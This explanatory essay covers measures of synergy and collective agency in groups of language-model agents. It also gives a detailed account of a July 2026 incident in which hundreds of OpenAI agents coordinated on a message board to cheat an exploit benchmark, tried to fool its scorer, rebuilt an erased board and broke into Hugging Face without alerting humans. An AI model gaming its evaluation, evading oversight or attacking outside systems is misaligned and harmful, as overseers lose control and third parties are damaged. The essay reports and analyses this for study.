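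If a company had no conscious experience, a fine could still deter it but couldn't make it suffer. Anyone who thinks that wrongdoers deserve to suffer would then have to look for a guilty person.

If the United States is conscious, the moral questions are much harder. Schwitzgebel asks whether ExxonMobil or an aircraft carrier would then be conscious too, and whether they would have rights, and says he doesn't know. We also wouldn't know what was good for a conscious nation. He advises anyone who believes a nation is conscious not to claim to know what enforcing an embargo feels like to it. If a state seceded, the rest of the country might be in agony or might feel no more than we do during a haircut, and we would have no obvious way to find out which.

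## Measuring whether language-model agents form more than a collection

A language model is an AI system trained to predict text, and an agent is a program that uses one to choose its next action and then carries it out. Developers often set several agents to work on the same job, and some describe the group as more than the sum of its parts. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, defined this phrase mathematically and tested it on groups of ten agents.

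### Why identical agents get stuck

Riedl used the guessing game that Theiner and colleagues had cited as evidence of group cognition in people. Each agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The only feedback is "too high" or "too low". The agents can't communicate, and they don't know what the others guessed or how many others there are.

A single player who could choose the total could use binary search, guessing the middle of the remaining range each time, to find any whole number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses. But this method can fail when several identical agents use it at once. Suppose three agents have a target of 40.

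| Round | Each agent's guess | Total | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 75 | Too high |
| 2 | 12 | 36 | Too low |
| 3 | 18 | 54 | Too high |
| 4 | 15 | 45 | Too high |
| 5 | 13 | 39 | Too low |
| 6 | 14 | 42 | Too high |

To each agent, 13 now looks too low and 14 too high, and there is no whole number in between. If the agents all keep switching between the two, the total will alternate between 39 and 42. Three identical guesses always add up to a multiple of three, so they can never make 40. Two agents need to guess 13 while the third guesses 14, but none of them has any reason to be the one that guesses 14. Ten identical agents have the same problem unless the target is a multiple of ten.

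### Two coins and a lamp

Riedl looks for synergy, which is information about an outcome that several parts provide only together. One bit is the amount of information we gain from seeing how a fair coin landed. The mutual information between X and Y, written I(X; Y), is the average amount of information we gain about Y by learning X.

Suppose we toss two coins, and a lamp lights if exactly one of them lands heads. Logicians call this rule exclusive-or. If we see only that the first coin landed heads, the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off, because that depends on the second coin. Each coin alone gives zero bits of information about the lamp. Together, the coins determine whether the lamp is on, so they give one bit, all of it synergy.

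Information can also be redundant, as when two newspapers print the same football score, or unique to one source. Partial information decomposition divides what two sources tell us about an outcome into these parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain that this leaves four unknowns and only three equations, so researchers have to choose a definition for one of the parts. They usually define redundancy, and different definitions can give quite different answers. If the lamp lights only when both coins land heads, each coin gives 0.31 bits about it and the two together give 0.81. One common definition sets redundancy to the smaller of the two single amounts, which makes the redundancy 0.31 bits and the synergy 0.50. But if we assume that two coins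 tossed separately can't share any information, the redundancy is zero and the synergy is only 0.81 − 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.19 bits.

### Scoring a group

Riedl measures how well the agents' guesses in one round predict what happens in the next. He compares each guess with an equal share of the target (a tenth in a group of ten) and sorts the results into high and low.

The pairwise measure is how much two agents' current guesses reveal about the next guesses of both, counting only the information that neither agent's guess gives alone. A group of ten has 45 pairs, and its score is the median across those pairs.

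The other main measure, the whole-minus-parts score, uses the group's error V, which is the total minus the target:

S = I(V_t; V_t+1) − Σ I(X_k,t; V_t+1).

The first term measures how well the group's error in round t predicts its error in the next round. The second adds up how well each agent's guess, X_k, predicts that next error by itself. If S is positive, the group's error predicts the next error better than the agents' guesses do, even when their separate contributions are added up.

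Redundancy lowers the score. When the three identical agents alternate between 13 and 14, we can predict from the current total whether the next total will be too high or too low, which is one bit of information. But each agent's guess provides the same bit, so S = 1 − 3 = −2. For ten such agents, S would be −9. A group can therefore have some synergy and still score below zero.

Some of the information measured in a short record also arises by chance. If we toss two unrelated coins ten times each, the results will usually look slightly related. Riedl therefore shuffles each group's record many times and checks whether the real record scores higher than the shuffled ones.

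One shuffle swaps the guesses among the agents within each round. Each round's total stays the same, but an agent that always guessed high loses its special role, so this tests whether it matters which agent made which guess. The other shuffle changes the order in time. Riedl describes it in the main text as breaking the alignment between agents while keeping each agent's own pattern, but according to his appendix, it cuts the record into short blocks of rounds and rearranges them identically for all agents. This keeps the agents aligned within each round, so it seems to be more a test of whether the order of rounds matters than of whether the agents respond to one another.

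### Personas and thinking about others

Riedl ran 600 groups of ten agents using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the instructions explained the game and recommended binary search. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. In the theory-of-mind condition, the agents had personas and instructions to consider what the others might guess and adjust their own guesses "to complement the group".

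The three conditions had similar success rates, but the groups seemed to coordinate differently. After a correction for chance, the typical S was above zero in all three. On the pairwise measure, 37 per cent of the plain groups, 44 per cent of the persona groups and 18 per cent of the theory-of-mind groups had significant synergy, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance.

So the agents that had to think about one another showed the least pairwise synergy. Riedl also calculated how well the current guesses of any three agents predicted the group's next error. After correction, this predictive power was about zero in the plain and persona conditions but clearly positive in the theory-of-mind condition, although three agents predicted hardly any better than the best two of them. Riedl concludes that the theory-of-mind groups were stable because their agents aligned with the shared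 feedback, which made much of their information redundant. Yet more of these groups contained agents with distinct habits, such as regularly guessing high.

Riedl thinks a good group needs both synergy and redundancy, because its members have to contribute different things towards the same goal. Neither predicted success by itself, but the combination did (p = 0.014). He used only the first ten rounds for this analysis. Groups that solve the puzzle stop playing, while groups that fail have more time to develop complicated patterns, so the full records could make synergy look harmful. About 23 per cent of the groups had finished before the tenth round, and he adjusted statistically for their absence.

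The evidence that the theory-of-mind instructions improved success by increasing synergy fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). The agents were instructed to take on complementary roles, so it is not very surprising that they did. The experiment shows that a developer can change how a group coordinates by rewording a prompt, but it is weaker evidence that agents would find such roles on their own.

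### Results from other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, running 100 groups in each condition. The last column shows the combined p-value for S, so a small number is evidence of synergy.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind | p for S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 0.662 |
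| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% | 0.0002 |

Personas improved the success rate of every model, and it didn't seem to matter which personas a group had. Adding the theory-of-mind instructions raised Llama 70B's success rate by two percentage points and lowered the success rates of the other three models.

Gemini's groups were the most successful, but their combined result for S was far from significant. Another test of whether the typical S was above zero did find synergy in Gemini's persona and theory-of-mind groups. Even so, having a high S is not the same as being good at the game.

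Qwen3, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, sometimes got stuck before it could guess. Its agents would write that 8 was too low, 9 was too high and guesses had to be whole numbers, and then go back to the instructions. The three agents with a target of 40 had the same problem. Some Qwen3 agents wrote that the other guesses might be changing but still couldn't settle on a number. Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

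### How firm the evidence is

When Riedl tested the GPT-4.1 groups one at a time, only 3.5 per cent had a significant S, fewer than we would expect by chance. But when he combined the p-values from all the groups, the result was highly significant (p < 10⁻¹⁶).

Both results can be correct. If each of 600 groups had a p-value of 0.2, none would be significant alone, but all of them would be extremely unlikely to lean the same way by chance. Riedl's data therefore probably contain a small effect spread over many groups. But a small bias in the method would produce the same pattern, so the conclusion depends heavily on his robustness checks.

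The checks on S are fairly reassuring. It stayed above zero when he removed steady trends, estimated the information differently, sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, or subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that mechanically follow binary search. When he limited the analysis to the first ten rounds, which leave much less data, he found significant synergy only in the theory-of-mind condition.

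The pairwise results were less stable. With steady trends removed and three levels used, the plain and persona groups showed significant synergy, but the theory-of-mind groups did not (p = 0.991). When Riedl instead subtracted the mechanical agents' behavior, only the theory-of-mind groups showed significant synergy (p = 0.025). He considers this the stricter test because it removes patterns that arise when agents follow the same feedback without coordinating. He may well be right, in which case much of the pairwise synergy in the other two conditions could be a by-product of binary search.

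Riedl also points out that he studied only one task and that a pairwise measure misses any synergy that requires three or more agents. He doesn't claim that the groups did better than a single agent would. The game gives a group no advantage, since it splits up a problem that one player could solve in nine guesses.

*Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes making that comparison routinely. Its measure is a group's performance divided by the best a single agent can do with the same resources, such as the same amount of text processed. If a group solves 60 per cent of a set of problems and a single agent with the same resources solves 75 per cent, the ratio is 0.8, and the group has done worse than the single agent however much synergy it has.

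### What synergy is evidence of

Synergy supports the processing claim. If a group's S is positive, some of the information about what the group will do next is spread over several agents, and we would miss it by studying them one at a time. But very simple systems can have this property too.

Suppose two lamps in a hallway share a faulty timer. Every minute, the timer either switches both lamps or leaves both alone, with equal probability. One minute in ten, on average, a loose wire also switches the left lamp. Let V be whether the lamps match, meaning that both are on or both are off. If they match now, there is a 90 per cent chance that they will match in a minute's time, so V gives about 0.53 bits about its next value. Seeing only that the left lamp is on tells us nothing about whether the two will match, and the same is true of the right lamp. So

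S = 0.53 − 0 − 0 = 0.53.

The pairwise synergy is also 0.53 bits. Nobody would say that the lamps think, and they don't affect each other, because the timer produces the whole pattern. Synergy alone therefore isn't enough to establish that the members of a group are responding to one another. Riedl's agents also receive a shared signal, although unlike the lamps they help to produce it.

The score also depends on what we decide to measure. S would be zero for the same hallway if V were whether the left lamp was on. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory does not determine which parts, outcome or timescale to use. In the guessing game, V is the distance from a target that Riedl set, so a positive score can't show that the group has a goal of its own.

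The formula for S comes from *Reconciling emergences*, a paper by Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) on physical and biological systems. *Greater than the parts* describes how researchers used the same approach to find emergence in simulated bird flocks and in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Riedl says that synergy does not imply sophisticated cognition or consciousness.

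Riedl and Rosas also apply the idea to people working with AI systems. If a system's question reminds a woman of an answer she already knew but had been unable to produce, they count the result as synergy because it appeared only when the two worked together. This example fits their definition and shows that the definition requires little.

Finding synergy in a group of agents doesn't show that the group reasons as a person does if brains, flocks and hallway lamps can all have synergy. That remains true despite brain research that might seem to give the same-kind claim better support. According to Riedl and Rosas, synergy in the human brain is concentrated in networks linked to higher cognition, and in several language models it is concentrated in the middle layers. They think such parallels will lead to testable predictions, and they may be right.

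### Better members or better rules

A group of agents may fail because its members aren't capable enough or because its rules keep them from getting the information they need. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, tried to separate these causes by varying the model and the rules independently.

One of Han's puzzles has 12 possible answers and 16 cards with clues that rule out some of those answers. Each agent sees a few of the cards and copies them into a standard form. A program checks the copies against the cards and combines them in a table, and a final agent uses the table to choose an answer. How well this works depends on how many of the clues the group sees.

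| Agents and cards | Decisive clues covered | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents with two cards each | 36% | 26% |
| Three agents with four cards each | 76% | 96% |
| Four agents with four cards each | 100% | 100% |

Agents using the small Llama 8B model with good rules beat agents using the much larger Llama 70B without those rules by 58 percentage points, although both groups called their models the same number of times. A more capable model can't use a clue that never reaches it, just as Rosa and Ines couldn't use a password that only Martin knew. In another puzzle, several agents repeated the same misleading clue. Checking each report against the evidence gave the smaller model a 68-point lead over the larger one, which had been relying on reports that agreed only because they shared a mistake.

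These results may overstate how much rules help reasoning, since ordinary software handled part of the task in the winning groups. The puzzles were also designed so that particular rules would help.

Han found that a rule was useless if it relied on something nobody could check. In a computer simulation, auditing a tenth of the agents' reports raised accuracy from 27 to 54 per cent when the auditor could recognise false ones. Penalties for lying, however severe, made no difference when the auditor couldn't. It isn't clear how far this applies to language models, because the ones Han tested were honest in all 2,400 decisions where they had an opportunity to misreport.

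Stronger models sometimes made the rules unnecessary. Han tested three newer models on three tasks, including keeping a record up to date and deciding which expert to trust. DeepSeek V3.2 did much better with working rules than with broken ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro benefited less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from them in any task, apparently because it could work out the same things from the raw information. Each task had only ten matched trials, so the comparison between models is rough, but it suggests that we can't always separate failures caused by members from failures caused by rules. A better model may be able to use a disorganised record that another model can't, but it won't help if a clue is missing altogether.

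### Two million agents on a website

MoltBook is a social media site for AI agents and has more than two million of them. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used disguised accounts to post 2,158 very difficult exam questions there. Only 35 received any comments. Four of those discussions contained a correct answer and three settled on it, a success rate of 0.14 per cent across all the questions. Two leading models working alone answered 7.0 and 15.7 per cent correctly.

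The researchers also posted 103 school maths problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments from different accounts. Other agents ignored 93 of the problems. They made 12 attempts to solve the other 10, and 11 of those attempts were correct. Even when agents only had to read a number and post the next one in a sequence, 35 of 50 posts received no reply.

Li and colleagues conclude that large numbers of agents don't automatically become collectively intelligent, and that the main obstacle on MoltBook is how rarely they interact. This seems right about the website, but nobody had asked the agents to answer these questions, and most people would probably ignore an exam they hadn't been asked to take. The maths problems suggest that at least some of the agents could have combined the facts if something had prompted them to.

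A group of agents can also seem intelligent without interacting, as the imaginary groups in the IQ experiment did. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) measures the accuracy of 100 agents in a simulated social network, partly by averaging their estimates of real quantities. For any set of estimates, even random ones, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the variance of the estimates. If the true value is 10 and two agents guess 8 and 14, their average squared error is 10 and the variance is 9, so the squared error of their average guess, 11, is only 1. To test whether discussion helps, the paper collects the agents' private estimates before and after it.

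### A general factor for groups of agents

Individual language models show something like the general factor that psychologists find in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used tests and found that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variation, compared with about 44 per cent for human teams. The number of factors may depend on the tests and models, as it did for teams. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found three separable factors, and a later analysis of many more models that found a general factor and a narrower one.

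Nobody seems to have published a similar test for groups of agents. Li and colleagues cite Woolley's research on human teams, but they compare a group with its best member rather than test whether groups that do well at one task also do well at others.

A test for a general factor would need to use the same model in every group. Otherwise, groups with a better model would do better at nearly everything, and the factor might measure only model quality. Researchers could vary the instructions, the rules and the number of agents, and give each group many different tasks. Riedl's main experiment kept the model the same and varied the instructions, but it had only one task, so there were no scores on other tasks to compare.

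## The July 2026 attack by hundreds of AI agents

Riedl and Han chose the agents in each of their groups and set each group's purpose. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI formed a much larger group that nobody had planned. Hundreds of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of tasks called ExploitGym and meant each agent to work alone. Two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, which both study the risks of AI, later spent six days at OpenAI going through the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined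 the attack.

A fault in the test led to the attack. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the required way, and agents given these tasks tended to look for ways to cheat. They soon found out how to produce the answers, but they expected an automatic scorer to read their records and reject any answer obtained by cheating. Most of the work on the board before the attack was about fooling this scorer, and the agents attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

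The board was well organised in some respects. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through others. The board also made possible some discoveries that no agent could have made alone. An agent stops running when it submits its task, so it can't find out how the scoring works, but some agents arranged for scoring information to reach the board after they had stopped. The processing claim is plainly true of this group.

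The evidence for anything more is weaker. The records were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and warn that it may have exaggerated how well those agents coordinated.

### Whose motives?

Wijk and colleagues write that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" an interest in the scorer. An attack can't have motives, so we need to ask who or what had them. The evidence is about individual agents. GPT-5.6 Sol read the reasoning that 100 agents wrote around the time they joined, and labelled the motives it found. It marked 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' records, 25 as following an assignment or dividing up the work, and 21 as helping their peers. The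 investigators had no time to check the labels closely, and an agent's written reason may not be the real cause of its action. But if the labels are roughly right, we can explain the attack by adding up individual motives, as we might explain a bank run.

The press tended to describe a single purpose or a single attacker. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported in July that "a group of OpenAI models" had broken in "to steal the answers". An article in Fortune (2026) had the heading "The AI didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". The attack involved hundreds of agents rather than a single AI, and many of them wrote that it went beyond their task. One explained why it carried on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

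That "we" reveals less than it seems to, because the agents also used the word for themselves individually. When others asked one agent to give up its own task for an experiment, it wrote that this would help the "team" but forfeit "our chance", where "our" meant that agent alone. Some agents did call the whole group a "swarm" or a "collective", and the investigators sometimes do too. These are reasonable names for a large group with shared projects, but they don't show that the group had a motive. Similarly, one agent wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the board. This is very weak evidence that the agent felt excited, and no evidence that the group felt anything.

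OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) instead describes the incident as "primarily driven by" one internal research model. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of this model and about 5 per cent used GPT-5.6 Sol. These proportions alone do little to show that the model drove the attack, since nearly all the agents that could have joined may have been copies of it.

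The investigators found 1,074 copies of the research model and 122 of GPT-5.6 Sol that had used the board. If 95 per cent of 700 attackers were copies of the research model and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, then roughly 62 per cent of the research model's copies on the board joined the attack, compared with about 29 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The model an agent ran on therefore seems to have affected whether it joined, although the two groups may also have differed in when they arrived and how long they could run.

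### Copies as members

Copies of a model start with the same dispositions but receive different tasks and read different things. We can therefore apply some mental terms to the model and others only to particular copies. A tendency to look for cheats can belong to the model, because it shows up in copies that have never been in contact. Knowledge that a particular experiment failed belongs only to the copies that ran it or read about it.

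Several events suggest that the dispositions were strong. On 6 July, before these tests began, OpenAI erased an earlier message board that agents had been using. Two days later, agents set up two new boards within about six hours, and the founder of the second didn't know about the first. Copies may also work together more easily. Agents often seemed to understand messages that looked too short to make sense, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that they had a shared context because they were the same or similar models.

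Being alike has a cost when the group is wrong. Averaging judgments helps less if the members tend to make the same mistakes. If each of *n* judgments has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

When 1,200 judges are independent, the typical error of their average is about a thirty-fifth of one judge's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is still about 71 per cent of one judge's, and adding more judges barely helps. The agents' false belief about the scorer may be an example of correlated error, since they had got it from reading the same article about ExploitGym. Hundreds of them worked for days on a problem that didn't exist.

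Copies don't always act alike, however. One agent described the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. In a comment on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a reader asked for the agent's name so that "virtuous agents are honored and remembered". But the agent and most of the attackers were probably copies of the same model. If so, the virtue can't be a stable trait of the model, and may have depended on what this copy happened to read first.

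### When several agents count as one

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) give a mathematical account of when we may treat several agents as one. Like Dennett, they judge by whether treating the group as one agent predicts its behaviour. They use causal models, which show how the parts of a system depend on one another and what would happen if somebody changed one of them.

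A part of the system is an agent if its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, is always the best one for some goal. Let *U* measure how well the goal is met, and let *c* stand for how everything else in the system works. A policy *s* is a best response if

E[*U* | *s*, *c*] ≥ E[*U* | *s*′, *c*] for every other possible policy *s*′,

so that no other policy would do better on average. Anything passes this test if its "goal" is equally satisfied by every outcome. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy would change in some circumstances. This excludes Dennett's lectern, which stays put whatever happens.

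For a group, we need a detailed model of the members and a simpler one in which the group appears as a single agent. Suppose we make a change *y* in the detailed model, see what happens, and summarise the result. We should get the same answer if we first translate *y* into a change ω(*y*) in the simple model:

P(summary of the detailed outcome | *y*) = P(simple outcome | ω(*y*)).

Their simplest example is an actor-critic system, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor picks an action. The actor's goal is a high prediction and the critic's goal is an accurate one, so neither has the reward itself as its goal.

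Such a system might choose between two routes for a delivery robot, the first worth three points and the second worth five. A good critic predicts these values, and the actor picks the second route. If roadworks reduce the second route's value to one point, the critic lowers its prediction and the actor switches to the first. The system responds to changes in the rewards just as a single agent seeking rewards would, so we can model it as one agent with a goal that neither part has. But this model leaves out the critic, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if somebody tampered with the critic.

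Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how well the single-agent description fits groups with different rules. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries would pollute. They then changed what the citizens wanted and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. Compared with assuming that pollution would stay the same, this method reduced the prediction error by 88.6 per cent when each country adopted its median voter's choice, but increased it by 9.3 per cent when a randomly chosen citizen decided. So whether a country behaves like one agent can depend on its voting rule, even if its citizens stay the same.

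We can use this account to judge when a group description is a faithful summary, but not to show that the group does something its members don't explain, because the simple model passes only if it agrees with the detailed one. Rupert could accept every result in the article. Jørgensen and colleagues say they don't claim to capture everything philosophers mean by agency.

### What we would need to know about July

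To apply the account to the attack, we would first have to decide which agents belonged to the group and what counted as its action, for example how much work went into each project. We would also need a goal that the group might have had, such as getting as many agents as possible to pass. Finally, we would need to know how the group's action would have changed in other circumstances, for example whether the agents would all have handed in their answers and stopped if they had learned that nobody was checking for cheating.

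The records cover only what happened, so we can't use them to determine what the agents would have done under different conditions. Somebody would have to run the agents again to find out, but OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated the research model and restricted access to it.

One of the theorems in the article may rule out a group agent here. If each member follows a fixed policy whatever happens elsewhere, and the simple model keeps all the information that the group's decision depends on, the group can't be a non-trivial agent. A language model's weights don't usually change while it works, so the theorem seems to apply if we treat everything an agent reads as input to one fixed policy, but not if we count learning something from the board as a change of policy. We would have to decide what counts as a change of policy before using the account.

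### Three readings of the attack

We could see the attackers as many copies doing what each was disposed to do, as a coordinated group without a mind of its own, or as a group agent. These readings lead us to expect different things.

| Reading | If the coordinators disappear | If somebody erases or alters the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Copies with the same dispositions | The others carry on much as before | New agents rebuild the board and try similar things |
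| Coordinated group | Shared projects stall until others learn the coordinators' jobs | Projects stop or change direction, depending on the messages |
| Group agent | The group reorganises and pursues the same goal | The group repairs the damage or finds another route to the same goal |

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once, for reasons the investigators don't know. All 11 of the agents that GPT-5.6 Sol had identified as the main coordinators of the attack were gone by early that morning, and activity fell sharply. The drop seems to support the second reading, but two other facts could also explain it: many ordinary members left at the same time, and the attack had produced little useful information about the scorer. By the next day another agent had become an important coordinator, which fits all three readings.

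The evidence about messages is better. The new boards that followed the erasure on 6 July support the first reading. But individual messages also changed what agents did, which dispositions alone don't explain. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked on the board for consent. Another vetoed the plan because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped it.

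The best evidence for a group agent is that some agents gave up their own chances of success to run risky experiments that would help the rest. But many of them believed they had already spoiled their chances, so the sacrifice may have seemed small to them. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments withdrew when its own turn came because it judged the risk to its task too great. The agents also invented a way of signing messages after one accidentally posted under another's name. This could be a group repairing itself, but individual agents proposed the signatures and others chose to copy them.

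The agents were therefore most plausibly a coordinated group whose members worked together easily because most were copies of one model. A stronger test of whether such a group is itself an agent would be to leave the board in place and gradually replace its users with agents whose tasks were solvable. If the newcomers kept working on ways to cheat that none of them needed, the project would have continued after its members' reasons for it were gone. An individualist could still say that the newcomers were following the instructions they found, as with the company that acted on its old minutes.

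### Oversight and responsibility

If shared dispositions fully explained the attack, OpenAI could find the problem by testing one copy at a time and fix it by retraining the model. If coordination also mattered, such tests would miss some of the danger, and someone would also have to monitor what the agents told each other. Among about 1,300 records, the investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists plans for changes in training, closer monitoring of the agents' written reasoning and tighter limits on network access, which make sense under either explanation. A group agent would be harder to control, because it might replace lost members and find new ways to communicate. Overseers would have to block its usual methods and test what the whole group then pursued.

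Talk of a swarm with its own motives could also draw attention away from the people involved. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend) as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. List and Pettit think we sometimes need a group agent to bear blame that its members can't. Here OpenAI chose the model, the number of copies and the safeguards, so it is hard to see what blame would be left for the swarm.

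### Forecasts of larger groups

Groups of agents will probably get larger. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, list large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence, defined as a system more capable than large human organisations. They estimate that effective computing power, which includes gains from better algorithms as well as from more and faster chips, is growing about tenfold a year. If that continued for three years and all the growth went into running more agents, a group of 1,200 could grow to 1.2 million.

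This is mainly a forecast about capability. The two million agents on MoltBook show that size alone doesn't make a group capable, and a very capable group might still have no goals beyond those of its members and developers. Jørgensen and colleagues warn that simple agents might accidentally form a collective agent with goals that no individual member has. But they have not yet developed a theory that predicts when this will happen, so it would be premature to put a probability on it.

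## One language model described as a society and as a mind

Each agent in the July attack was a separate copy of a model, so it was at least clear what the members of the group were. Some researchers now look for a group inside a single copy. Their evidence comes from reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long working text, called a trace, before they answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that these traces resemble a conversation between people with different personalities, and that this resemblance helps explain why the models do well.

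Other researchers describe a single model as one mind, with attention, memory and a mental workspace. As with groups, it matters whether these words refer to the same processes as in people.

### Conversations in the working

Kim and colleagues gave six models the same 8,262 problems in subjects such as logic, mathematics and science. They mainly compared two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a reasoning model called R1 and an ordinary model called V3 built on the same base. They used another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count four kinds of passage in the traces: questions followed by answers, switches to a new approach, disagreements such as "Wait, that can't be right", and attempts to reconcile conflicting ideas.

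When the researchers compared traces on the same problem and adjusted for length, R1's were about 35 percentage points more likely than V3's to contain a question and its answer, 21 points more likely to contain a switch, and 19 points more likely to contain a reconciliation. A second pair of models showed a similar pattern. Gemini's counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's, scoring between 0.63 and 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

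R1's training differed from V3's in many ways, so this comparison can't show that conversational writing makes a model more accurate. Two experiments with smaller models give better evidence.

In the first experiment, Kim and colleagues used a small model trained to imitate R1. They found a pattern in its internal activity that usually accompanies words like "Oh!" in conversation, and added this pattern while the model was writing, a technique known as steering. The task was a number puzzle called Countdown, in which the model might have to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. One solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On 1,024 puzzles, adding the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

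The other experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. Nine-tenths of the reward was for a correct answer and one-tenth for the right format, with nothing for sounding like a conversation. In 250 training steps, a small Qwen model's accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent, and questions and disagreements became more common in its traces.

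Kim and colleagues then trained some models on dialogues and others on monologues that solved the same problems. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the Qwen model trained on dialogues got 38 per cent right, while the one trained on monologues got 28 per cent. For a small Llama model, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 per cent. A Qwen model without this initial training learned more slowly than the one trained on dialogues but eventually caught up.

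These experiments support the claim that first training small models to imitate written dialogue helps them learn a few fairly simple tasks faster. They don't show how far this explains the success of much larger models.

### One voice or several

The claim that a trace contains several perspectives depends on a different measurement. Gemini read each trace, estimated how many speakers it seemed to have, filled in a short personality questionnaire for each speaker and assigned every word to one of them. It found five perspectives in R1's trace for a chemistry problem, including a sceptical checker. When the task was to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", it found seven in R1's trace and one in V3's.

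Kim and colleagues tested this method on 1,196 debates between people, after removing the speakers' names. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers correlated with the true numbers at 0.86. It assigned 82 per cent of the words to the right speaker when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four.

Every debate had at least two speakers, so the test shows that Gemini can tell different people apart, but not that it can recognise one person arguing with himself. If a playwright wrote a quarrel between two sisters, Gemini would probably find two speakers, which would be right in one sense, but it would be wrong to conclude that two people had written the scene.

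The steering experiment doesn't show that there are several thinkers either. People say "Oh!" when doing a crossword alone. Adding the pattern also led the model to check its results almost six more times per trace. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, checking and similar habits account for only about a fifth of the improvement, but this figure depends on assumptions about what causes what. Surprise could help a model notice mistakes without creating a second point of view.

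By step 120 of the reinforcement learning, one trace contained the word "we". Kim and colleagues interpret this as two simulated personas recognising that they were a group. But mathematicians often write "we" in proofs they worked out alone, so the word is no better evidence of a group here than it was in the July attack.

Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one computational mind's simulation of a discussion. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) are less cautious and write of a society of thought "debating inside every reasoning model". Two of the three also worked on Kim and colleagues' study, which analysed traces from only two large reasoning models. The study's experiments support the processing claim, since text that raises and answers objections seems to help, but they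 give little reason to think that anyone in the trace holds those objections.

### Working from the wrong maze

Some critics doubt that we should read traces as thoughts at all. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that traces often help a model without showing the reader how it reached its answer.

Their best evidence comes from models trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, the steps a standard search method took to solve it, and the correct path. The method's steps follow strict rules, so a program could check whether the steps a model wrote were valid and led to its answer. The models often found a correct path after writing invalid steps.

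The researchers then trained other models on examples whose working came from a different maze. These models did about as well as those trained on the correct working, and sometimes better. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed the two kinds of example. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern in the working matters more than its meaning.

They propose that we think of a trace as text that a model adds to a problem to make a correct answer more likely. In simplified form, the added text is useful if

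P(correct | problem + added text) > P(correct | problem).

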